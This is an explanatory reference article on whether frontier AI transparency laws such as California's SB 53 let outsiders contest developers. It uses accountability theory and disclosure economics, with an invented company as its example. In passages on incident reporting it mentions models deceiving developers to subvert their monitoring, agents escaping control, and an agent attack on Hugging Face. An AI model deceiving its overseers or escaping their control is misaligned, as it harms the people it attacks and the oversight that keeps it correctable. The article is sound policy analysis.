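# Whether mandated frontier AI transparency gives outsiders enough to contest developers

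## The documents, the laws and the outsiders who read them

Frontier AI transparency laws require companies that train the most capable AI models to document how they look for and limit severe dangers in those models, and to publish part of that documentation. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The European Union's AI Act places related duties on developers. Many of the companies had already published similar documents voluntarily, and the laws make much of that practice mandatory.

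### Frontier models and the two documents about them

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains, at great expense, on very large amounts of data and that can power many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 as examples from March 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all three.

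A statute needs a more stable definition of "frontier". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, bases its definition on computing power. A foundation model is a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train it, including later fine-tuning. The definition appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a public archive of AI policy documents. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

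A threshold based on computing operations can leave out a risky model. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models at the time fell below the threshold even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is also hard for outsiders to tell which models meet the threshold, because developers don't have to publish a new model's training compute. Legislators evidently noticed this difficulty, since they told the state's Department of Technology, which reviews the definitions every year, to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who falls under the law.

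A safety framework is a developer's standing document on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. SB 53 calls it a frontier AI framework and covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon. Frameworks usually commit the developer to adding certain safeguards or holding a model back if it shows a certain dangerous ability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

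A system card is a developer's report on one model at release, covering its abilities, tests and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card. California requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a system card can serve as one.

So the framework states what a developer promises to do for all its future models, while the card describes a single model. Anthropic's 2025 publications, as Bommasani and colleagues describe them, show how the two fit together. Anthropic's rule at the time required a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, the company reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need these safeguards. In the card for Claude Opus 4, in May, it reported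 that it had added them because it could not rule out the need. A reader of the May card would know that the safeguards were in place, but would also have to read the rule to ask whether Anthropic added them when its rule required them. Even then, the test results that decide the matter came from Anthropic itself.

### From voluntary promise to statute

The promise to publish frameworks became international on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the text. Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to name the thresholds at which a severe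 risk would become intolerable. Each also undertook, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

The companies also promised to be open about how they carried all this out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The commitments name nobody other than the company to judge that balance, and no authority that could penalise a signatory for doing nothing.

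California's legislature was meanwhile working on a stricter bill, SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have made developers of large models publish safety protocols and submit them to external audits, according to The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security*. Developers would also have needed the means to switch off models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller and more specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he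 wanted rules based on firmer evidence and asked a group of experts to help provide it.

That group published the California Report on 17 June 2025. Its leaders were the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. They proposed the principle "trust but verify" and endorsed no bill. They reasoned that developers know more about their models than anyone else does, so a government should draw on that knowledge by having them disclose it. But they also reasoned that a company that profits from a product has a motive to slant what it discloses, so somebody else must be able to check it.

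Bommasani and colleagues base the second step on history. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that cast doubt on it, and oil companies forecast global warming fairly accurately while telling the public that the science was unsettled. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. They describe disclosure as a foundation for accountability but "often insufficient" without means of verification, such as third-party evaluation, legal protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events. They also argue that disclosures should often be public, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are frequently the first to notice that a technology is doing harm.

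Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt another of his bills, SB 53, around these recommendations. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the bill as a way to write the companies' voluntary commitments into law. The legislature wrote in the statute that it was acting because, although the major developers already published frameworks, not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto. Since 1 January 2026 large developers have had to publish a framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model.

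SB 53 brings back the size threshold that Newsom had criticised in SB 1047, but not external audits. Singer and Phillips-Robins report that an earlier version of the bill would have required audits for some systems, but lawmakers removed the provision before passage. In the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the three leaders of the working group say only that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

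*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the task of verification to the state. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. The report comes from people close to the law. Singer was also a lead writer of the California Report, and one of his co-authors on *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, while another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. As they describe it, the public can read what companies choose to say under the "trust" half of the principle but has no guaranteed role in verification.

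Lawmakers have begun to add checks by independent bodies. Illinois will require annual third-party audits from 2028. In September 2026, Newsom signed another California bill, SB 813. Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes it as a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks.

The European Union's AI Act, which covers "general-purpose AI models" (its term for foundation models), divides disclosures among readers differently. According to Bommasani and colleagues, developers must tell the public about their training data and copyright policies, while disclosures on matters such as risk mitigation go to EU and national authorities and to firms that build products on the model.

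### Who the outsiders are

An outsider here is anyone without a developer's internal access or a regulator's powers, including watchdog groups, journalists, researchers, legislators and people whom a model has harmed or might harm. These groups can do very different things with a disclosure.

A watchdog group that believes a developer has violated SB 53 can complain to California's attorney general, who alone can sue for the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Private parties have no right to sue for noncompliance, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents (four kinds of serious event listed in the statute) to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review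 the public's.

A person injured by a model cannot sue under SB 53 either, but the statute leaves other legal remedies unchanged. They could bring an ordinary claim, perhaps for negligence, and use the developer's published framework as evidence of what the company knew or had committed to do.

Journalists and researchers can act without an official taking up their case. A reporter can compare a developer's system card with its framework and publish any mismatch, and a researcher can test the released model and compare the results with the developer's. Their findings are addressed to the public, whose reaction can affect the company's reputation.

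Legislators can change the rules. Bommasani and colleagues count informing those changes among the main uses of disclosure, since knowing what developers do about safety helps a government judge whether it needs to intervene further. Legislators are only partly outsiders, because the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may send them incident reports that the public cannot obtain. But they have no access of their own to a developer's tests.

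Finally, buyers can refuse to buy a model if they aren't satisfied with what the developer tells them about it. Public agencies need information about a model before they can buy it responsibly, and large customers, public or private, can ask for more than the published documents contain.

### Three kinds of objection

Outsiders need different information from a document depending on what they want to prove. This reference divides objections to a developer into three kinds, using its own categories rather than any statute's. The example of each kind involves an invented company, Northfield AI.

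An objection of breach is the claim that a developer broke a rule it had published or was bound by. In its framework, Northfield promises that outside specialists will test every new model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons. The system card for its latest model lists only tests by Northfield's own staff. A watchdog group objects that the company broke this promise.

An objection of adequacy is that a developer's rule or safeguard is too weak even if followed. Suppose Northfield brings in the specialists as promised, but the framework requires them only to give the model a written exam. A biologist could object that an exam cannot show whether the model could coach a novice through laboratory work.

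An objection of accuracy is a claim that something a developer reported is false or misleading. Suppose Northfield reports in its card that its model refused 99 percent of dangerous requests. A researcher sends similar requests to the released model, gets help with a third of them, and objects that the figure is misleading.

One episode can support more than one objection. If Northfield had written in its card that outside specialists tested the model when none did, it would have both broken its rule and misreported the testing.

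SB 53 treats the three unequally. A large developer risks a penalty if it fails to follow its own framework. It also risks one if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. It risks no penalty for faithfully following a weak framework. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that the law does not specify which standards or methods a framework must contain. The biologist in the example would have little to report to the attorney general and would do better to approach a legislator, a newspaper or one of Northfield's customers.

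Those bodies also require different degrees of proof. An editor may run a story on an unexplained gap between two public documents, the attorney general has to establish a violation in a civil action, and a customer needs only a doubt. What counts as "enough" therefore depends on the objection, who makes it and which body hears it. The question is whether the documents that developers must now publish let a particular outsider make a well-founded objection about breach, adequacy or accuracy to someone with the power to act on it.

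## What an objector needs, and whether a developer's own report can supply it

The case for letting people challenge the powerful comes from political philosophy, where it mostly concerns governments. Philip Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Case for Depoliticising Government*, starts from the state's power to coerce. He considers that power arbitrary if officials could use it for ends that citizens do not share, even if they are too decent to do so. Elections are one check on it, and a duty to give reasons is another. In what Pettit calls a "republic of reasons", the state has to justify its decisions by interests that all citizens have in common, and anyone can dispute the justification.

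Pettit argues that to dispute a decision, citizens need channels for learning of it and arguing against it. They might argue that the official reasons serve no common interest, or that the reasons are sound but do not support the decision. They also need a forum that can review the decision fairly and effectively, such as a court, a parliamentary committee or even a public gathering.

Pettit's concern with dependence carries over from states to frontier developers, although a developer cannot tax or imprison anyone and may pursue profit without apology. In a passage quoted in *Freedom and Political Form* (Axtmann, 2019), Pettit holds that a person is unfree if her choices depend on someone else's continued goodwill, even if that person never interferes. The possible victims of a biological attack planned with a model's help never agreed to rely on the developer's safeguards, and they can't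 opt out. They depend on the company's care much as Pettit's citizens depend on the goodwill of officials, although the company exposes them to a danger and does not itself interfere with their choices.

Axtmann thinks Pettit gives ordinary people too small a role. They may choose their representatives and contest decisions, but Pettit wants them to decide policy only rarely. A critic of AI transparency laws could make the same complaint, since a right to challenge the rules that developers write for themselves is much less than a say in writing them. That dispute is about who should govern AI, and even people who want a say in writing the rules would need an effective right to challenge them.

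### Why publishing is not yet accountability

Pettit describes an ideal, whereas Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives a definition that readers can compare with an actual arrangement. An actor is accountable to a forum if it has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens treats informing, debating and judging as stages of one relationship. He argues that if the actor cannot face consequences, it has only provided information and nobody has held it to account.

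By this definition, publishing a system card does not make a company accountable. Bovens calls transparency a prerequisite because it can give a forum the information it needs, but publication alone does not lead any particular forum to examine that information. He also excludes statements that an organisation addresses to the public at large. Accountability requires a specific person or body that can ask follow-up questions and get replies.

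Bovens's account is more favourable to outsiders in other respects. Consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and the body that exposes a failure need not be the one that punishes it. Ombudsmen and audit offices often cannot enforce their findings, but they report them and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. A watchdog group that complains to California's attorney general is attempting something similar. But Bovens doubts whether interest groups are full accountability forums, because they often cannot pass judgement or impose sanctions. They also tend to lack the middle stage, since a developer can ignore a watchdog group's letter asking how it ran a test.

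### Information that its readers can judge

Even a powerful forum can do little with information it cannot assess. In *Trust and Transparency*, a BBC Reith Lecture, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued that transparency destroys secrecy but may not limit deception, which does the real damage to trust. She added that it can even create new opportunities to deceive the public, because people have more claims and counterclaims to sort through. Falling Walls' *How Intelligent Accountability Can Stop Bureaucratic Excess and Improve Governance* reports her later view that institutions need more relevant standards of communication than transparency usually demands. A company can meet a bare transparency requirement by putting a document online, but to communicate, it has to give a particular audience something they can follow and test.

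*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates O'Neill's point with an example. A doctor could describe in detail his contribution to the study of ulcers, which would help a patient choose between two doctors, but the patient might need four years of medical school to understand it. The doctor could instead say that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Any patient can understand that, but nobody can check it, because it isn't clear what "best" means. Similarly, a developer writing a system card can either print a table of test results that only specialists can interpret or write that its safeguards are robust.

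O'Neill also warns that excessive rules on transparency can undermine trust, according to REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her research for Britain's assessment of university research. She rejects suspicion as a general attitude and wants people to weigh particular reasons for it in particular contexts. The lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* at Gresham College describes the goal as placing and refusing trust intelligently. A reader who distrusts every system card equally is not refusing trust intelligently, and has no objection to make without a reason to doubt a specific claim by a specific developer.

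*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) argues against the assumption that seeing a system is enough to know how it works and govern it. It sets out ten limits of the transparency ideal and focuses on algorithmic systems, where it finds the ideal particularly inadequate. For example, the developer of a frontier model could publish all of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and nobody could tell by reading them whether the model would help a novice make a pathogen. Someone would have to test it, and a tester who found that it did help would still need someone with the power to act on the finding.

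### A test of four parts

Together these arguments suggest what an outsider needs in order to make a well-founded objection:

- a standard to object by;
- a fact about what the developer did;
- a means to check that fact;
- a body that must answer, with the power to question the developer and to impose some consequence.

*Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* (Papadopoulos, 2023) quotes a similar list from the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom accountability involves establishing facts, applying standards to conduct and being able to sanction it. The test above separates the fact from the means to check it, because in frontier AI the developer usually supplies the fact and may be the only party able to confirm it.

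Objections of breach, adequacy and accuracy need these parts in different forms.

| | Breach | Adequacy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The developer's own rule or a legal duty, precise enough to break | A yardstick from elsewhere, such as expert practice or a rival's rule | The truth |
| Fact | What the developer did | What the rule or safeguard consists of | What the developer reported, and what was really the case |
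| Check | Easy if the developer admits the fact, otherwise essential | Unnecessary for the wording of a rule, essential for how well a safeguard works | Always essential |
| Body | The attorney general, the press | Legislators, customers, the press | The attorney general, the press |

An objector can prove a breach from published documents alone if the developer has in effect admitted it. Northfield AI, the invented company, promised tests by outside specialists, but its system card listed only tests by its own staff. The watchdog group hardly needs to check that fact, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing omission. If Northfield had written that specialists did test the model, the group would need to hear from one of them to confirm it.

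An objection about adequacy requires the least from the developer. A biologist who thinks a written exam is too weak a test can read the rule and compare it with what she knows about laboratory work. But at least in California, no institution has to respond to her objection.

The researcher who doubts Northfield's 99 percent refusal rate has to test it himself. He can do this because he can buy access to the model and send it requests. He could not test a claim this way if it were about an unreleased model or about how the company's staff use a model internally.

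The case is harder if Northfield drops its promise about outside specialists and writes instead that it will "apply safeguards appropriate to the level of risk". Suppose the watchdog group then learns from an impeccable source that the company released a model with almost no safeguards. The group has a fact and has checked it, and the attorney general can sue. But the group still has no objection of breach, because Northfield can reply that it judged the risk to be low. An objection of accuracy is little stronger, since it is hard to prove that the safeguards were not "appropriate".

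The group can still make the objection of adequacy. Without any inside information, it can point to the sentence itself and argue that a rule nothing could breach does not limit anybody. It may even be able to judge the sentence against the risk thresholds that the Seoul commitments called for. But this objection gives the attorney general nothing to enforce, so Northfield's vague wording has moved the dispute away from the one official who could seek a penalty. A law that penalises broken promises without setting their content gives every developer some reason to write vaguely.

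A developer's past practice can make a vague rule somewhat more specific. If Northfield described outside tests as "appropriate" in its last three system cards and then skipped them without explanation, a journalist would have something to report, though it is much less certain that the attorney general would have a legal case.

### When silence counts as bad news

A developer's report can often supply the standard and the claimed fact, but not an independent check. In a well-known economic theory, that hardly matters because sellers voluntarily reveal everything they know about their products, good and bad. Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently published versions of this theory in the same year, according to lecture notes from Duke University (2025).

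Grossman explains it with boxes of apples. A box can hold anything from no apples to 100, and only the seller knows how many are inside. He may label the box with the number, label it "at least" some number, or leave it blank, but he may not lie. Suppose first that many sellers each have one box. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets out the reasoning from the top down:

1. The seller with 100 apples labels his box, because he then gets the best price.
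2. Buyers conclude that any blank box holds 99 apples at most.
3. The seller with 99 apples now loses money by leaving his box blank, so he labels it too.
4. The same reasoning applies to 98, to 97 and so on, until only an empty box is worth leaving blank.

This result is called "unravelling" because sellers give up their silence one after another. Grossman showed that it also holds for a monopolist. If a lone seller writes "at least six apples", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, since with seven he would have written "at least seven" and charged more. Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with the statement, and a seller who knows this does best to tell the whole truth. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman has several pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme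 skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything.

The theory gives outsiders a good rule for reading vague promises, which is to treat them as if the developer had disclosed nothing. For example, a promise of "safeguards appropriate to the level of risk" is compatible with almost any safeguards. The theory also weakens the case for transparency laws, because if readers already treat silence as bad news, a law against lying is enough and mandatory disclosure adds nothing.

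But the result depends on conditions that often don't hold in frontier AI. The Duke notes list two, that the seller always has the information and the market knows it, and that disclosure costs nothing. An outsider who finds no result for some dangerous ability in a system card cannot tell whether the model did badly or the developer never ran the test. A developer with a bad result can therefore stay silent and look the same as one with no result. A legal duty helps because once every large developer has to assess catastrophic risk and summarise the assessment, none can plausibly claim to have nothing to report on the whole subject. A developer can still stay silent about a particular test that no rule requires.

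A developer can also have a good reason to leave details out, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen might be useful to an attacker. *Silence is Safest* studies a further complication, a sender who does not know what its audience would like to hear. Everybody agrees that more apples are better, but a high score on a virology test might please a drug company and alarm a biosecurity expert.

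Verification is the most important condition. Grossman considers only truthful statements that anyone can easily confirm after the sale, and Milgrom assumes that the buyer can detect withholding. If buyers could never open the boxes and sellers could lie with impunity, every seller would write "100". Buyers would learn nothing from the labels, and being sceptical of blank boxes wouldn't help them because there would be none.

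### How far a reassuring report should reassure

Few developers can lie as freely as those sellers, so a developer's own report is usually some evidence about its safeguards. That evidence is weaker the more often a developer with poor safeguards would publish a reassuring report anyway.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the safeguards on a new model are inadequate. She believes that a developer with adequate safeguards publishes a reassuring report 95 percent of the time, and that a developer with inadequate ones does so 70 percent of the time. All these figures are invented. Out of 1,000 such models, 800 have adequate safeguards, and 760 of those come with a reassuring report. The other 200 have inadequate safeguards, and 140 of those come with a reassuring report too. So of the 900 reassuring reports, 140 are about models with inadequate safeguards:

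(0.20 × 0.70) ÷ (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.14 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 16%

After reading the whole report, she lowered her estimate from 20 percent to about 16. Her estimate could have changed just as little if the report had been long, detailed and well written, because a developer with bad safeguards is nearly as likely to publish a reassuring report as one with good safeguards.

If an independent checker is added and only 20 percent of the models with inadequate safeguards still get a reassuring report, that makes 40 models instead of 140. The reader's estimate falls to 40 out of 800, or 5 percent. A more suspicious reader, who started at 50 percent, would end at about 42 percent with the self-report alone and about 17 percent with the checker. She might reasonably want more evidence in either case, but only the checker lowers her estimate by much.

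The checker has to examine the right thing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that even someone who must report everything truthfully can steer an audience by choosing what to investigate. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the law requires him to report his investigation in full. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she initially believes there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty.

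Of 1,000 such defendants, 300 are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge would acquit them all, and a perfect investigation would lead to 300 convictions. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a cruder method that points to all 300 guilty defendants and slightly fewer than 300 of the 700 innocent ones. Anyone it points to is slightly more likely to be guilty than not, so the judge convicts nearly 600 people. The prosecutor has hidden nothing, and the judge knows exactly how the method works.

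Northfield could do something similar by choosing an exam that dangerous models often fail. An auditor who confirmed that the company reported its exam results correctly would rule out the objection that the results are inaccurate, but not the biologist's objection that the exam is inadequate. To make that objection, she needs the card to describe the exam in enough detail for her to judge it.

### What an unchecked promise is still worth

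Developers and legislators can fairly reply that outsiders don't have to verify a promise on the day it is published, because it stays on record. Suppose Northfield promises in January to have outside specialists test every model, and in November a former employee reveals that the company cancelled the tests in March. The watchdog group could not have checked the promise in January, but in November it can judge Northfield against it. Without a published promise, the group and Northfield would still have to argue about whether the company should have used outside specialists at all.

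Grossman makes a version of this argument too. Buyers can't easily verify how well a car was built, but they can tell when it breaks down. A warranty against breakdown can therefore stand in for a guarantee of quality that nobody could check. Grossman argues that if the manufacturer offers less than a full warranty, rational buyers conclude that it is trying to mislead them about the car's quality. A developer could make comparable promises about visible events, such as promising to withdraw a model if outside testers get past its safeguards.

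The comparison works less well for the worst risks. Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, but the chance that someone misuses a model also depends on who tries. And a remedy after an attack that kills thousands of people is a poor substitute for knowing about the risk beforehand.

Penalties for false statements can partly substitute for a checker. Milgrom's salesman cannot misreport his data, and Milgrom suggests a truth-in-advertising law as one possible reason. California's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk could have the same effect. How much it helps depends on why developers with inadequate safeguards publish reassuring reports. Suppose that, of the 140 such reports in the example, 60 come from developers who know about the problem and 80 from developers whose own tests missed it. A penalty that deterred all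 60 liars would leave 80 misleading reports among 840 reassuring ones, lowering the reader's estimate of the chance that safeguards are inadequate from 16 percent to about 10 percent. The remaining 80 developers believe what they wrote, so a larger fine would not change their reports, although better tests might. The liars will be deterred only if they expect to be caught.

Some outsiders need only enough suspicion to start an inquiry, not proof. A legislator can ask questions at a hearing based only on a doubt, and an official with investigative powers may then obtain the evidence that the objector lacked. The self-report can also provide grounds for suspicion. In the example, 100 of the 1,000 reports are not reassuring, and 60 of those concern models with inadequate safeguards. A reader who sees one of these 100 reports should raise her estimate of the chance that the model's safeguards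 are inadequate from 20 percent to 60 percent, which is ample reason to ask for an investigation.

Publication can also change behaviour before anyone objects. Bovens observes that actors often anticipate a forum's verdict and adjust their conduct. He notes that when Dutch and British authorities put school inspection reports online, there was little evidence that many parents acted on them, but head teachers increasingly felt they had to account for themselves in public. However, inspectors rather than the schools wrote those reports.

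The argument from suspicion is limited in practice because someone has to decide whom to investigate. If ten developers publish reassuring reports, the reader in the example has the same 16 percent doubt about each, and an attorney general with a small staff has no reason to start with any one of them. To single out a developer, an objector needs something specific, such as a precise promise and the company's admission that it broke it. Developers choose how precise their promises and admissions are, except where the law sets the requirement.

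## What California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, specifies the subjects a developer must write about but leaves most of the detail to the developer. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and described transparency as its means of ensuring safety and accountability. How much the law helps someone contest a developer depends on its wording.

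### Which companies must publish

The law applies to any company that has trained or started to train a frontier model, and it counts the computing power the company intends to use as well as what it has already used. If a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's original training and another 2 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the threshold of 10²⁶, so the law covers the model. A researcher who estimated only the original training run would wrongly conclude that the company did not have to publish anything.

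The $500 million revenue test for a "large" developer counts its affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory controlled by a big corporation has the heavier duties. An independent laboratory with little revenue does not have to publish a framework, even if its model is very capable.

### Ten subjects and a duty to comply

The framework that a large developer must publish and follow has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

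1. drawing on national standards, international standards and the industry's best practices;
2. setting thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
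6. updating the framework, and deciding when it has changed a model enough to owe the public a new report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

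This list lets a watchdog group show from the framework alone that a developer has broken the law by omitting a required subject, such as internal use. But a developer can cover a subject just by describing its approach, and the statute sets no minimum for what that approach must be. Northfield AI could meet the requirement to address the use of third parties by writing that it "considers outside testing where appropriate".

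The company can also change its commitments. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a "material modification" it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not define "material" or set any standard for the justification. Northfield might treat a change from "will test" to "may test" as a clarification that needs no justification, even though a watchdog group would say it removes the commitment to test.

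The 30-day deadline can also leave outsiders relying on a framework the developer has already changed. If Northfield's managers drop the promise of outside testing on 1 March, release an untested model on 10 March and publish the new framework on 30 March, they have met the deadline. A group that objected on 10 March could have seen only the old version, and the statute does not settle which version bound Northfield that day. The statute also does not require developers to keep old versions online, so outsiders need their own copies to find out what changed.

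### The report on each new model

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report has to give:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

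Little of this would help anyone judge whether the model is dangerous. Large developers must also publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to fulfil them.

The item on third-party evaluators is probably the most useful to someone challenging a developer. Developers must report the extent of these evaluators' involvement, so one that used none has to say so, and that admission could prove that it broke a promise in its framework.

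For risk assessments and their results, however, the developer has to publish only a summary. The statute prescribes no tests, format or level of detail. It encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these reports. Northfield could write, "We assessed the model's ability to help with biological weapons and found that it remained below our threshold." That sentence summarises an assessment and its result, but a biologist reading it could not tell which tests the company ran, how close the model came to the threshold or whether anyone tried hard to make it fail. The attorney general might argue that such a thin report does not comply, but the statute provides little to measure it against.

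Developers also have some control over when they owe a report. The statute does not define a "substantially modified" model, and each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a model qualifies. A company that updates a model every few weeks could set a high threshold and publish no new report for most updates.

Under SB 53, a developer need not publish a report on a model, however capable, until it makes the model available to others. Giving an outside evaluator access does not count. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choice. The office keeps these summaries confidential. Outsiders can read how a developer says it manages internal use in general, but SB 53 gives them no way to learn what it found about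 a particular unreleased model.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute recognises four kinds of incident:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
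- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

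The first three all require actual harm. The theft of the weights of the world's most capable model would not be a reportable incident until somebody was hurt. If agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a developer's control, broke into a hundred companies and did $900 million of damage without injuring anyone, that would not be reportable either. On the most natural reading, it would also not be a catastrophe, because the damage is below the statute's $1 billion threshold. A fall in a victim's share price does not count as damage.

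Deception by a model is the only incident developers must report before anyone is harmed, and outsiders are badly placed to detect it. They would have to know what the model did, what the developer's monitoring showed, and whether the behaviour arose in a test meant to provoke it. The developer also has to judge whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, so two companies could disagree about whether to report the same behaviour.

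These limits became a practical problem in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter regulation wanted a lower threshold to cover more such incidents. In September, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the reporting duty to a range of "loss-of-control incidents", which suggests he did not think the existing definitions clearly covered them. A lawyer could argue that the agents' conduct amounted to deception, but nothing SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish would settle whether it did.

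The office may review reports from members of the public but does not have to. These reports must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and say whether it involved internal use. A person who noticed strange traffic from a developer's agents on her company's network could describe the traffic, but she would rarely know enough to show that it met the legal definition.

Most of what developers report stays with the state, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. A reader could learn from it that incidents had doubled, but not which companies had them, and so could not use it to object to any one developer.

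### Who can enforce the law

Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. A large developer can be penalized if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a forbidden misleading statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. The total could be higher if one episode involved several violations, but the statute has no rule for counting them.

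SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, report incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the attorney general would have to use another law to penalize them for failing to do so.

The statute bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and also forbids large developers to mislead anyone about whether they have followed their frameworks. A developer has a defence only if its statement was both reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that honestly believed a careless claim could still be liable.

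The defence is a serious obstacle for an outsider who disputes the accuracy of a developer's statement. Suppose a researcher disproves Northfield's claimed 99 percent refusal rate. Northfield can reply that its own tests were reasonable and produced the figure it published. Only the company's records would show whether its staff had seen worse results and left them out.

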